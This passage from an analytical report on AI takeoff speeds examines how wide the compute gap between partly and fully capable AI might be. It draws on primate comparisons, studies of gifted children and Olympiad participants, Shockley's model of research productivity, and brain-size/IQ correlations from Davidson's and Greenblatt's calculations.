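However, culture could also have made larger brains worthwhile, alongside better algorithms. An animal that can learn from others has more to learn, so it gains more from a brain that can store it. If culture caused much of the growth in brain size, that growth is weaker evidence about how algorithms and hardware interact. Yudkowsky claims only a qualitative result, which is that human intelligence required about four times the brain size and five million years of better algorithms, rather than a hundredfold increase in hardware.

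His view also implies that the gap in Davidson's calculation is too small. Effective compute includes software, so if algorithms explain most of the difference between chimpanzees and people, Davidson's allowance of 3 for software is too low. A factor of 100 would make the gap 5 OOMs. Takeoff wouldn't necessarily be slower, because a single discovery might supply several of those OOMs at once. For the same reason, a forecaster couldn't work out how long takeoff would last by dividing the gap by a steady yearly rate.

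### How much of the difference is culture?

People can build computers partly because they can use what earlier people discovered. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with European explorers who starved where local people had lived well for generations. The explorers had human brains, but they didn't know how to find and prepare the local food.

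Jacob Cannell goes further in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), describing human brains as standard primate brains, scaled up somewhat and trained for longer. He thinks that people without culture aren't much smarter than apes, and that the great change came when language let people share what they had learned. He doesn't expect AI to repeat this change, because he thinks it can happen only once. Quintin Pope similarly argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the rise of humans is a poor analogy for AI training, because other animals lose most of what each generation learns.

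Tests on young children partly support this explanation. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children were no better than chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better at social tasks such as learning from a demonstration, as we would expect if people's main advantage were in acquiring culture. However, children of that age have years of development ahead, so the test can't show that adults' advantage is also mainly social.

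Yudkowsky accepts that culture makes the comparison harder to interpret, but he doubts that culture alone explains the difference between species, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that people have exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy themselves and pass on whole skills, which people can't do. One could reply that most of the benefit came from first being able to accumulate knowledge, and that sharing it more efficiently would add less. Yudkowsky answers that the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought greater gains than either.

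This dispute is mainly about how far AI could surpass people. The culture explanation has a more definite effect on the effective compute gap, which ends when AI can do everything people do. Developers train AI on human writing, so even weak AI starts with much of the accumulated culture that explains some of the difference between chimpanzees and people. Davidson's calculation attributes all of that difference to larger brains and better software, so it underestimates the gap.

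### Did evolution favour the wrong skills?

Christiano (2018) raises a separate problem in *Takeoff speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at making technology, doing science and accumulating culture partly because natural selection mainly rewarded them for other things. But AI developers choose systems for their usefulness at every stage, so an AI with a chimpanzee's computing power could be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

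One counterargument is that developers might also overlook something simple. If a small change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, evolution went a long time without producing it, and AI could improve suddenly when someone found a similar change. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replies that developers needn't be better than evolution at finding improvements. The commenter argues that natural selection didn't consistently favor culture because it had little immediate value for a chimpanzee's survival, whereas developers would notice and keep any change that made AI more useful.

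Christiano's argument also implies a wider gap. Suppose a chimpanzee-sized brain that evolved for office work could do 40% of cognitive tasks. Going from that brain to a human one would then cover only the range from 40% to 100%, and getting from 20% to 40% would take more computation. Davidson already allows for this in his remark about rats, since he imagines rats that evolved for the work, but he doesn't allow for it in his chimpanzee estimate.

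The reviewer adds that primates all have similar brains, so a scaled-up chimpanzee would probably overtake people at nearly everything within about a twofold increase in size. AI is built differently, so it will probably overtake people much less evenly. The reviewer doesn't consider this conclusive, because great strength in some areas can make up for weakness in others, as human ingenuity makes up for running slower than cheetahs.

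### A low estimate, not a central one

Culture, natural selection and AI's uneven abilities all suggest that the gap is wider than the 1 to 2 OOMs estimated from chimpanzees, so these objections raise the best guess as well as adding uncertainty. If larger brains and better software account for only half of the relevant difference in ability, and each OOM adds the same amount, the gap would be 2 to 4 OOMs. The half is only an illustration, but Davidson's combined guess of 3 OOMs is easier to defend than the chimpanzee estimate alone.

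The gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them could still be narrow. Culture can't explain why only one species of ape learned to use language so fully, and the brain changes that allowed it needed at most about four times the hardware. AI may have similar thresholds, in which case a modest increase in computation could automate a large share of work at once. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore a good reason to keep 1 OOM within the range of estimates for the gap.

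## Do more able people produce more research, and how much more?

Brain size matters to a forecast only if the ability that comes with it increases output. More able people do seem to produce more research. Studies that follow people from childhood find that those with higher test scores later publish and patent more, even within the most able 1% of the population. The size of the effect is harder to measure because papers and patents also depend on opportunity, persistence and luck.

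### Children in the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project, measured its participants' ability long before they had careers. They took the SAT, a college entrance exam, by the age of 13. Gifted children tend to get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but their scores on an exam for 17-year-olds vary widely, so the researchers could tell the very able from the extremely able.

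In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) split more than 2,300 people from the top 1% of ability into quarters by SAT score and compared the quarters more than 25 years later. The top quarter had 3.0 times the bottom quarter's odds of holding a patent, 3.6 times its odds of having a doctorate, and 4.6 to 5.0 times its odds of having a scholarly or literary publication, according to *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, a web page from RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests.

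These figures are ratios of odds, though the web page treats them as how many times more likely each outcome was. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of odds is close to a ratio of chances for rare achievements such as patents, but not for common ones. If 20% of the bottom quarter had earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of the top quarter had, a little more than twice as many.

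If the participants' IQs were spread like those of the top 1% of the population, the bottom quarter would average about 136 and the top quarter about 147. On that assumption, a gap of only 11 IQ points roughly tripled the odds of a patent. The true gap could be wider, since a talent search may over-represent extreme scorers.

Lubinski and Benbow also give results for two groups of children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning: 320 from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. Their estimated IQs were around 160 or more. By mid-career, 15% of the SMPY group and 9% of the Duke group held a patent, against about 1% of the general population. One person in the Duke group held 43 patents. But only 24% of the SMPY group and 39% of the Duke group had published a peer-reviewed paper.

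Many of them presumably chose other work, and their test scores partly predict what kind. Among 563 SMPY participants, those who later held patents tended to have been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability as teenagers, while those who published in the humanities had the opposite profile. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* summarizes this line of research as showing that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts in what field.

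*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a test before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students from America's best mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes. By their mid-30s, the two groups had been about equally successful, for example in winning top tenure-track posts (academic jobs that can become permanent). The people picked by one childhood test had therefore done as well as those whom elite universities had chosen on years of grades, references and demonstrated interest in science.

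### What Olympiad scores predict

SMPY mostly records whether someone has published or patented at all. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measured how much people published. It followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who try to solve six hard problems worth 7 points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11.

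Agarwal and Gaule matched these names to records of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015. They also checked who had been invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians and who had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics. They compared participants from the same country and the same year's contest. The last column below shows their results scaled up to a difference of one SD in score.

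| Outcome | Share of all participants | Per extra point | Per SD of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics PhD | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 points |
| Congress speaker | 1% | +0.1 points | +1.1 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 points | +0.3 points |
| Publications | – | +2.6% | about +33% |
| Citations | – | +4.3% | about +60% |

An extra SD of score is associated with a third more publications, about double the chance of speaking at the Congress, and more than double the chance of a Fields Medal. So ability seems to matter more for outstanding research than for routine papers. Agarwal and Gaule reach the same conclusion by comparing Olympiad medallists who earned a mathematics PhD with other mathematics PhDs. The medallists published more, and the difference was much larger for Congress talks and Fields Medals. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal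 as someone with a PhD from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The exact multiple is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 Olympiad participants won a Fields Medal.

Points on the hardest Olympiad problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. A medal might help someone's career by impressing universities, which would make scores predict success even if they measured nothing useful. But that can't explain this difference, because medals depend only on the total score.

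Agarwal and Gaule counted only work in mathematics, so a brilliant participant who became a biologist or a banker appears to have produced little or nothing. Part of the 33% figure for publications therefore reflects who became a mathematician rather than how productive mathematicians were, which makes it too high as a measure of productivity. But one SD among Olympiad contestants is probably a much smaller difference in ability than one SD in the whole population, so a population SD could correspond to a good deal more than 33%.

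### Why studies of working scientists find weaker links

Some older studies found weak links between working scientists' IQs and how often other researchers cited them. This doesn't show that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough to be a scientist, because scientists have already been heavily selected for ability. In a blog post about their paper, Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that physicists with PhDs have an average IQ of about 140.

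Suppose ability and research output would correlate at 0.3 if everyone did research, and a field admits only people with IQs above 130. IQs within the field would have an SD of about 5 points instead of 15. As in the student samples described earlier, this range restriction would shrink the correlation, in this case to about 0.10, even though each IQ point still added as much output as it would in the whole population. A study of 200 scientists would then fail to detect the link about 70% of the time.

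Universities also select for other qualities, which hides the effect further. Someone with an IQ of 125 might get into a good physics department only by being unusually inventive or hard-working, whereas someone with an IQ of 150 might get in without being either. People in the department with lower IQs would then tend to have more of these other qualities, which would make up for part of the difference in output.

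Lubinski and Benbow blame poor study design for the belief in a threshold above which extra ability is useless. They say a fair test needs exams hard enough to tell very able people apart, a large sample, several measures of rare achievement, and enough time for people to achieve something. SMPY meets all four conditions. But most of the research they cite against the threshold comes from SMPY or their own group, so the Olympiad results are a valuable separate check.

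### Opportunity and credit

Testing people's ability in childhood avoids the problem of selection into science, but it doesn't control for differences in opportunity. A child with a high score may also have well-educated parents, and may later attend a better university and have more helpful supervisors.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) partly addresses this by comparing people with the same level of education. The study followed 1,586 SMPY participants for more than 25 years and grouped them by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, master's or doctorate. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after also accounting for university quality.

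This method could overstate the effect of ability, because two people with the same degree may still come from very different families. It could also understate the effect, because ability helps people get the degree, and comparing only people with equal degrees leaves that benefit out.

The Olympiad data show how much opportunity can matter. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, so the gap in publications was about as large as for a score 13 points lower, which is more than one SD. Agarwal and Gaule mention other possible reasons for the difference, such as contestants in poorer countries training harder for the contest or entering it mainly to get into a good university. But worse universities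 and a greater need to earn money seem likely to explain at least some of it.

They also describe two studies of inventors. Aghion and colleagues (2017) found that scores on a visuospatial test from the Finnish army's entrance exam predicted who became an inventor, but only weakly. In the United States, Bell and colleagues (2019) found that children who did well in mathematics in third grade were more likely to patent inventions later. But children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Some of this difference could come from ability, since richer children may also do better at mathematics, but ability would need to have a very strong effect to explain all of it.

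Early success can also produce more success, because a researcher with one well-known paper finds it easier to get grants, students and invitations, which lead to more papers. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. It turns a small early difference in ability or luck into a large difference in output.

Credit for discoveries also exaggerates differences between researchers. If two researchers could both solve a problem, one in ten months and the other in eleven, the faster one publishes and the slower one may have nothing to publish. Their publication lists would make the first look many times as productive, but without the first, the second would have solved the problem only a month later.

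This weakens an argument based on Albert Einstein. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum post, starts from 1905, when he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity while working at a patent office. It infers that around his level a small advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in accomplishment. One commenter replies that Einstein found so much because he was somewhat more insightful than anyone else and reached the undiscovered physics first, so his success reveals little about how ability generally relates to output. Another thinks his advantage was creativity rather than raw brainpower. General relativity supports the post better, since it is less obvious that anyone else was about to find it. But one person chosen for his extraordinary achievements can't show how much a typical increase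 in ability raises output.

### Why research output is so unequal

Researchers' output varies far more than their IQs do. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, found in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ much less in simpler activities such as running a mile or speaking quickly. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

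Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes a series of steps, and failing at any of them means no paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, gives his list. A researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. make good use of criticism
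7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

If the steps are independent, a researcher's chance of getting from an idea to a paper is the product of the chances of success at each one:

output ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Suppose an idea must pass eight steps to become a paper, and an average researcher has a 50% chance at each step. One in 256 of this researcher's ideas becomes a paper. Someone who is 20% better at each step has a 60% chance each time, so about one idea in 60 becomes a paper. This person publishes 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times as much as the average researcher without being remarkable at any one step. Someone who is 50% better at each step publishes about 26 times as much, and someone who is 63% better publishes about fifty times as much.

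Multiplying also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of output should therefore follow a bell curve, which makes output log-normal, so many people produce little and a few produce a great deal. *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* (Montroll and Shlesinger, 1982) derives this result for any task that needs many independent subtasks to succeed.

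Several of Shockley's steps depend at least as much on temperament as on ability. Submitting a paper takes determination, and revising it takes persistence. The model would imply very steep returns to intelligence if extra ability helped at every step. But if a gain in ability makes someone 20% better at only the first three steps, output rises by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.7, instead of the 4.3 that would come from a 20% improvement at every step.

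Improvement also helps less when the steps are easy. Someone who already succeeds 90% of the time at each step would multiply their output by only 2.3 if they became perfect. One serious weakness can cancel many strengths. A researcher who is 20% better than average at seven steps but only a tenth as good as average at the eighth publishes about a third as much as an average one. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes of this kind, says that improving several stages turns the remaining ones into severe bottlenecks. One reader of the ecologist's post notes that people can get round a weak step by collaborating, so the model may describe teams better than individuals.

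The Matthew effect could produce much the same distribution as Shockley's model, so unequal output doesn't prove that the model is right. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley try to distinguish such mechanisms by the exact shape of the distribution, and they associate the log-normal with differences that grow in proportion. Shockley's multiplied steps and the Matthew effect's accumulating advantages both involve proportional differences, so a log-normal curve alone can't separate them. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

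We also can't infer much from the inequality about how well anyone could have predicted who would produce the most. A popular claim is that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. An informal review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), accepts that such differences can be very important but warns that people often oversell them. A fifty-fold gap between two scientists might come from ability, the other qualities on Shockley's list, or luck with an early project.

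### Does brain size predict research?

The brain-scan studies described earlier did not measure research output, and the closest thing they measured was education. In the British sample that Nave and colleagues studied, brain size correlated at 0.12 with educational attainment and at 0.19 with scores on a short intelligence test. Education is a weak stand-in for research, since most people with degrees never publish a paper, but the result shows that brain size is linked to more than test scores.

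Without direct evidence, the correlation between brain size and research output can be estimated by multiplying the correlation between brain size and ability (0.24) by the correlation between ability and output (assumed to be 0.3), which gives 0.07. This estimate is correct only if brain size has no connection with output except through ability.

The reason lies in the partial correlation, which measures how closely brain size and output are related among people of the same ability. Call brain size *B*, ability *A* and output *R*:

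partial correlation = (*r*(BR) − *r*(BA) × *r*(AR)) ÷ √[(1 − *r*(BA)²)(1 − *r*(AR)²)]

If brain size matters only through ability, the partial correlation is zero, so *r*(BR) must equal the product, 0.07. If it might matter in other ways, the partial correlation could be anything from −1 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the lowest and highest possible values:

*r*(BR) = *r*(BA) × *r*(AR) ± √[(1 − *r*(BA)²)(1 − *r*(AR)²)]

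If two of the correlations are 0.24 and 0.3, the third is 0.07 ± 0.93, so it could be anywhere from −0.85 to almost 1, and even its sign is uncertain. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.15.

Nobody expects a value near either extreme, but other connections between brain size and research output could easily change the answer. Men have larger brains on average, and for much of history they had far more opportunity to do research. In Nave and colleagues' sample, being male had a correlation of 0.62 with brain size. Suppose being male adds 0.1 SDs of research output for each SD of the sex variable, for reasons unrelated to ability. This would add 0.06 to the correlation between brain size and output, nearly doubling it, even though the increase would not come from larger brains producing more research.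 Researchers could remove this connection by comparing people of the same sex, but they would also have to account for wealth, nutrition and anything else that affects both brain size and output.

We can use the education figure to check the assumption roughly. Brain size and intelligence had a correlation of 0.25 in this sample after correction for measurement error. If brain size affected education only through ability, ability and education would need a correlation of 0.12 ÷ 0.25, or 0.48. That is plausible, so we don't need another connection to explain the data, but we can't rule one out.

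Even a correlation of 0.07 could correspond to a noticeable difference in output, because output varies so much. Suppose Shockley's fifty-fold range runs from two SDs below the mean of log output to two SDs above it. If ability and log output have a correlation of 0.3, one extra SD of ability would be associated with about 34% more research. If we use the causal estimate of 0.2 for brain size and ability, a brain one SD larger adds 0.2 SDs of ability, and therefore about 6% more research.

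If an SD of ability makes someone 20% better at all eight of Shockley's steps, output rises 4.3-fold per SD of ability, and a brain one SD larger adds about 34% to output instead of 6%. Varying the estimated effect of brain size on ability across its plausible range, from 0.15 to 0.25, only changes the 6% to between 4% and 8%. The effect of ability on research is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the effect of brain size on ability.

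## How is the correlation turned into a compute gap?

Davidson and Greenblatt both leave out research output and relate brain size directly to IQ and to the computation needed to train an AI model. Davidson calculates an effective compute gap, while Greenblatt calculates an ability slope, in standard deviations per order of magnitude of training compute. The two calculations are nearly the same once they are in the same units.

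### Davidson's calculation

The calculation in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has five steps:

1. A brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. Davidson settled on this figure after spending a few hours with papers on brain volume and IQ.
2. The computation a brain performs each second is proportional to its volume, so 10% more computation also adds 4.5 points.
3. An AI model gains as much from 10% more computation per second as a person would.
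4. Increasing something by 10% about 24 times makes it ten times larger, because ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1 = 24.2. A model ten times larger therefore gains 24 × 4.5 points, or about 110.
5. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train, which is 2 OOMs.

As in the animal comparison, the square comes from compute-optimal scaling. A model twice as large processes twice as many examples, and each example takes twice as much computation, so training takes four times as much.

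To connect IQ with work, Davidson relies on the intuition that AI equivalent to a person with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks, and that AI equivalent to a person with an IQ of 155 could do practically all of them. The two are 110 IQ points apart, so the compute gap is 2 OOMs. About 1 person in 8,000 has an IQ below 45, and about 1 in 8,000 has an IQ above 155, so the range covers nearly everyone.

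He also shows how the gap could be smaller. People with larger brains don't live through more experience, so a brain ten times larger would perform only ten times as much computation while learning. If AI training is like that, the same 110 points require 1 OOM instead of 2. Alternatively, the range of ability could be narrower. An IQ range of 70 to 125 spans 55 points, which halves the gap to 1 OOM. Making both changes cuts the gap to 0.5 OOMs.

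In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson rounds the gain from a 10% larger brain up to about 5 IQ points and considers a brain three times larger. Tripling brain size takes about 11.5 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 58 points. A model three times larger needs roughly ten times the training compute, so that tenfold increase would cover the whole IQ range from 70 to 125.

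Davidson takes about 1 OOM as the overall result. He then raises his best guess to 2–3 OOMs because AI will be much better at some tasks than at others, but he still considers 0.5 OOMs possible.

### Greenblatt's calculation

In a footnote to his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts with his figure of 0.3 SDs of IQ for a brain 12% larger. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 such steps (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12 = 20.3), so it adds 20 × 0.3, or about 6 SDs of IQ, which is roughly 90 points.

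If training compute is proportional to brain size, each OOM of compute adds 6 SDs. Greenblatt also considers compute-optimal scaling, under which a tenfold increase in size requires 2 OOMs of compute, so each OOM adds 3 SDs. Davidson uses the same two rules for training compute.

### The same calculation in the same units

Davidson and Greenblatt both use a gain of 4.5 IQ points, Davidson for a brain 10% larger and Greenblatt for one 12% larger. For a tenfold increase in brain size, this gives a gain of about 109 points using Davidson's figure and about 91 using Greenblatt's.

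Any estimate of the correlation can go through the same steps. If *r* is the correlation and one SD of brain size is 12%, then:

IQ points per tenfold increase in size = 15 × *r* × (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12) ≈ 305*r*

Setting this equal to Davidson's 109 points gives an *r* of about 0.36, well above the 0.25 to 0.30 that seems fair for the population and about double the 0.18 between siblings. The 5 points in his forum post imply about 0.40.

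Davidson doesn't state a correlation, so he may instead have assumed a smaller SD. If one SD of brain size were 10%, a correlation of 0.30 would give his 4.5 points. The SD is probably closer to 12%, at least for men and women together. In Nave and colleagues' British sample, a correlation of 0.19 and a gain of about 2 IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres imply an SD of about 140 cubic centimetres, or 12% of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain.

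*The evolution of human intelligence* (2006) combines 19 brain-scan studies and estimates that additive genetic differences produce a spread in brain size of about 7.8% of the average. If those differences account for 80% of the variation in brain size, the whole spread is 7.8% ÷ √0.8, or 8.7%. One possible reason this differs from the earlier figure is that brain sizes vary less within one sex. If the 8.7% describes men and women separately, the sex difference in the British sample would raise it to about 11% for everyone together.

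The correlation and the SD have to come from the same kind of sample. Using a correlation from a mixed-sex sample with the smaller SD from one sex would make the slope look about a quarter too steep.

The gap follows from the slope:

gap in OOMs = *k* × span in IQ points ÷ 305*r*

Here *k* is 1 if training compute is proportional to model size and 2 if it is proportional to the square of model size. The table applies this formula to four correlations. The gaps were calculated for this report and are not figures that Davidson or Greenblatt published.

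| Correlation | Points per tenfold size | 55 points, compute ∝ size | 55 points, compute ∝ size² | 110 points, compute ∝ size | 110 points, compute ∝ size² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (siblings) | 55 | 1.0 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs |
| 0.24 (meta-analysis) | 73 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 91 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.36 (implied by Davidson) | 110 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

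The bottom row reproduces Davidson's results. Replacing his implied correlation with the sibling figure doubles all four. For the 110-point span with the square rule, the gap grows from 2 OOMs to 4, which adds about four years to takeoff at the speed in Davidson's illustration, or 20 months at Greenblatt's.

The correlation, the span, and the choice between size and its square can each change the gap by a factor of two. Together they change it by a factor of eight, from 0.5 to 4 OOMs. More brain scans could narrow down only the correlation. The span depends on a judgement about which jobs people with different IQs could do, and the choice between size and its square depends on how AI learns.

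If the causal correlation is 0.2, the middle of the plausible range, a tenfold increase in size adds 61 points. The gap is then 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs if compute is proportional to size, and 1.8 to 3.6 OOMs if compute is proportional to the square of size.

### Is volume a good measure of computation?

Scanners measure a brain's volume, not its computation. Davidson expects computation to be proportional to the number of synapses. He cites evidence that, across primates, the number of synapses per unit of volume is constant, while the number of neurons rises with about the 0.9 power of volume. A primate brain ten times larger would have ten times as many synapses but only about eight times as many neurons. So if computation is proportional to the number of synapses, volume is a good proxy for computation.

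Neuron count might be a better measure than brain volume, and using it should make the slope steeper. The only relevant human data Davidson found came from Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), with a sample of 94. Larger brains had fewer neurons per unit of volume, so a brain with 85% more volume had only about 61% more neurons. The number of neurons therefore rises with about the 0.77 power of volume (ln 1.61 ÷ ln 1.85 = 0.77).

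A person with 10% more neurons would then typically have a brain about 13% larger. If 10% more volume goes with 4.5 more IQ points, 10% more neurons would go with 4.5 ÷ 0.77, or about 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in computation would add about 140 points instead of 110, and Davidson's 2-OOM gap would shrink to about 1.6 OOMs.

Davidson warns that he may have made a mistake here. The arithmetic is correct if people with larger brains score higher only because they have more neurons, and if each neuron does the same amount of computation regardless of brain size. But if synapses are evenly spread through the tissue, as in the primate data, the sparser neurons in a large brain have more synapses each, and the correction isn't needed. Davidson leaves it out to be cautious.

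Greenblatt considers a correction in the other direction. A larger brain has more neurons for each neuron to connect to, so the number of synapses might grow faster than volume. A 12% larger brain would then do over 12% more computation, so the same gain in IQ would come from a larger increase in compute.

If synapses rose with the square of volume, a brain 12% larger would have 25% more of them. A tenfold increase in computation would then correspond to only about 10 SDs of brain size, and the slope would fall from 6 SDs of IQ per OOM to 3. Greenblatt also gives a case halfway between proportional and quadratic growth, in which a brain 12% larger has 19% more synapses. He says this yields 5 SDs per OOM, but that seems to be a slip, because a tenfold increase takes about 13 successive increases of 19%, and 13 × 0.3 is about 4 SDs.

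This correction changes the compute of the brain itself, so it applies in addition to the choice of whether training compute scales with size or its square. If we assume both the halfway case and the square rule, training compute rises with the cube of brain volume. The slope is then about 2 SDs per OOM, which matches the bottom of the 2–6 range in Greenblatt's main text.

His evidence is that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per cortical neuron than people, but the difference appears to be small. According to Davidson's figures, people have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and a little over three times as many synapses. A brain three times as large would have more than five times as many synapses in Greenblatt's halfway case and nine times as many in his quadratic case.

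Using uncorrected volume is reasonable without similar counts from people who differ in brain size. Davidson's correction would reduce every gap in the table by about a quarter, and Greenblatt's halfway case would increase each one by half. Doubling or halving the correlation would change the gaps more than either of these adjustments.

### Larger brains don't get more data

The square rule has a more basic problem. It adds the cost of extra training data, which people with larger brains don't get.

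In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Davidson's reviewer concludes that the human comparison should give a gap half as large as the one from the square rule. Greenblatt gives a related argument as one reason why a slope of 6 SDs per OOM might be too low. Machine-learning developers get better results when they increase model size and data together than when they increase size alone. With ten times the compute, a developer could make a model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much data. This should work better than imitating a larger brain by using all the extra compute to increase size.

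Davidson makes the same point about chimpanzees in his forum post. With compute-optimal scaling, a model three times larger is trained on three times as much data, but people learn for only one to two times as long as chimpanzees. An AI might therefore gain more from a threefold increase in size than our ancestors did.

The square rule may still be justified, because brains may be better than present AI at learning from limited experience. A larger brain might then benefit from its size without more data, while a larger model would need more data for the same gain. Davidson says in a footnote that the comparison could go either way, because human learning might scale better than machine learning, but only developers can increase the data to match the size of the learner. The human evidence alone supports the columns where compute is proportional to size. The square columns also rely on a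 guess that AI uses extra size less efficiently than brains do when learning.

Brains and AI models also differ in how much computation they use when thinking, as opposed to training. A brain ten times larger uses ten times as much, while an AI model trained with ten times the compute is only about three times larger and so uses about three times as much. Some of the larger brain's advantage could come from this extra computation. Greenblatt thinks this lowers the slope from 6 SDs to about 4 or 5 per tenfold improvement in algorithms.

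### Extrapolating twenty standard deviations

About 95% of people have brains within two standard deviations of the average size, and the largest of these brains is only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. The argument requires a difference of a full order of magnitude, and this is about a fifth of that on a log scale.

In Davidson's calculation, if only brain size changed, an average brain would have to shrink to less than a third of its size to lower someone's IQ from 100 to 45, and grow to more than three times its size to raise it to 155. The smaller brain would be about as large as a chimpanzee's, and the larger one about as heavy as an elephant's. At a causal correlation of 0.2, reaching 155 would take a brain eight times the average size. Real people with an IQ of 155 have brains of fairly ordinary size and score highly because of other differences.

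It also assumes a logarithmic relationship, in which each 10% increase in brain size adds the same number of IQ points. A linear relationship, in which each extra cubic centimetre adds the same number of points, would fit the human data about as well. At a correlation of 0.3, the linear form predicts that a brain 24% larger than average adds 9.0 IQ points and the logarithmic form predicts 8.5, a difference too small for any existing study to detect.

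The two forms give very different results for large differences in brain size. A brain ten times the average size adds 91 points in the logarithmic form and about 340 in the linear form. The linear form subtracts 4.5 points for each 12% reduction from the average brain size, so a person with no brain would have an IQ of about 62, which means the form must be wrong for much smaller brains. This doesn't prove that the logarithmic form is right for much larger brains, but the logarithmic form is the better choice for a range that starts as low as 45.

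The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* describes a model of this kind, in which intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute. As intelligence increases, the chance of succeeding at a particular task rises along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero far below the level the task requires and close to 100% far above it, with most of the change in between. So even if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of intelligence, AI could go from failing at a task to doing it reliably over a fairly small increase in compute.

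Large changes in size might also work better for AI models than for brains. Davidson suggests that a larger model could perform more calculations one after another, and that developers could easily adjust the algorithm slightly to suit the new size. Someone born with a brain ten times larger would still have a design that evolved for a much smaller one. If brains would work badly at that size, a curve from human data could underestimate how much AI gains from being larger. But developers won't necessarily find the right changes, so this is more a reason to widen the uncertainty than to adjust the estimate by a particular amount.

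### How many OOMs span the human range?

A shorter calculation on the forum LessWrong shows how much depends on the choice between the linear and logarithmic forms. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the pseudonymous tickybob (2025) supposes that differences in the number of cortical neurons explain all differences in intelligence, and calculates how much neuron counts would then have to vary.

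The number of neurons has an SD of 10–17%, and brain size accounts for about 5–15% of the variation in test scores. tickybob uses 17% and 5%. For brain size to account for all of the variation instead of 5%, the SD would have to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ √0.05, or 4.47, to 76%. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above average, and so would need 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 5.9, times the average number of neurons.

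A model 5.9 times larger needs about 36 times the training compute under the square rule, so the distance from an average person to a historic genius is about 1.5 OOMs. tickybob calls this slightly less than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and stresses that it is a toy model. Changing the inputs doesn't change the result much. An SD of 10% and the top figure of 15% for brain size's share of the variation give 0.9 OOMs.

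This is the same calculation as Davidson's and Greenblatt's, but in linear form. If brain size explains 5% of the variation, the correlation is √0.05, or 0.22. Dividing the SDs of intelligence by 0.22 gives the SDs of neurons needed to produce them. Multiplying the spread by 4.47 has the same effect.

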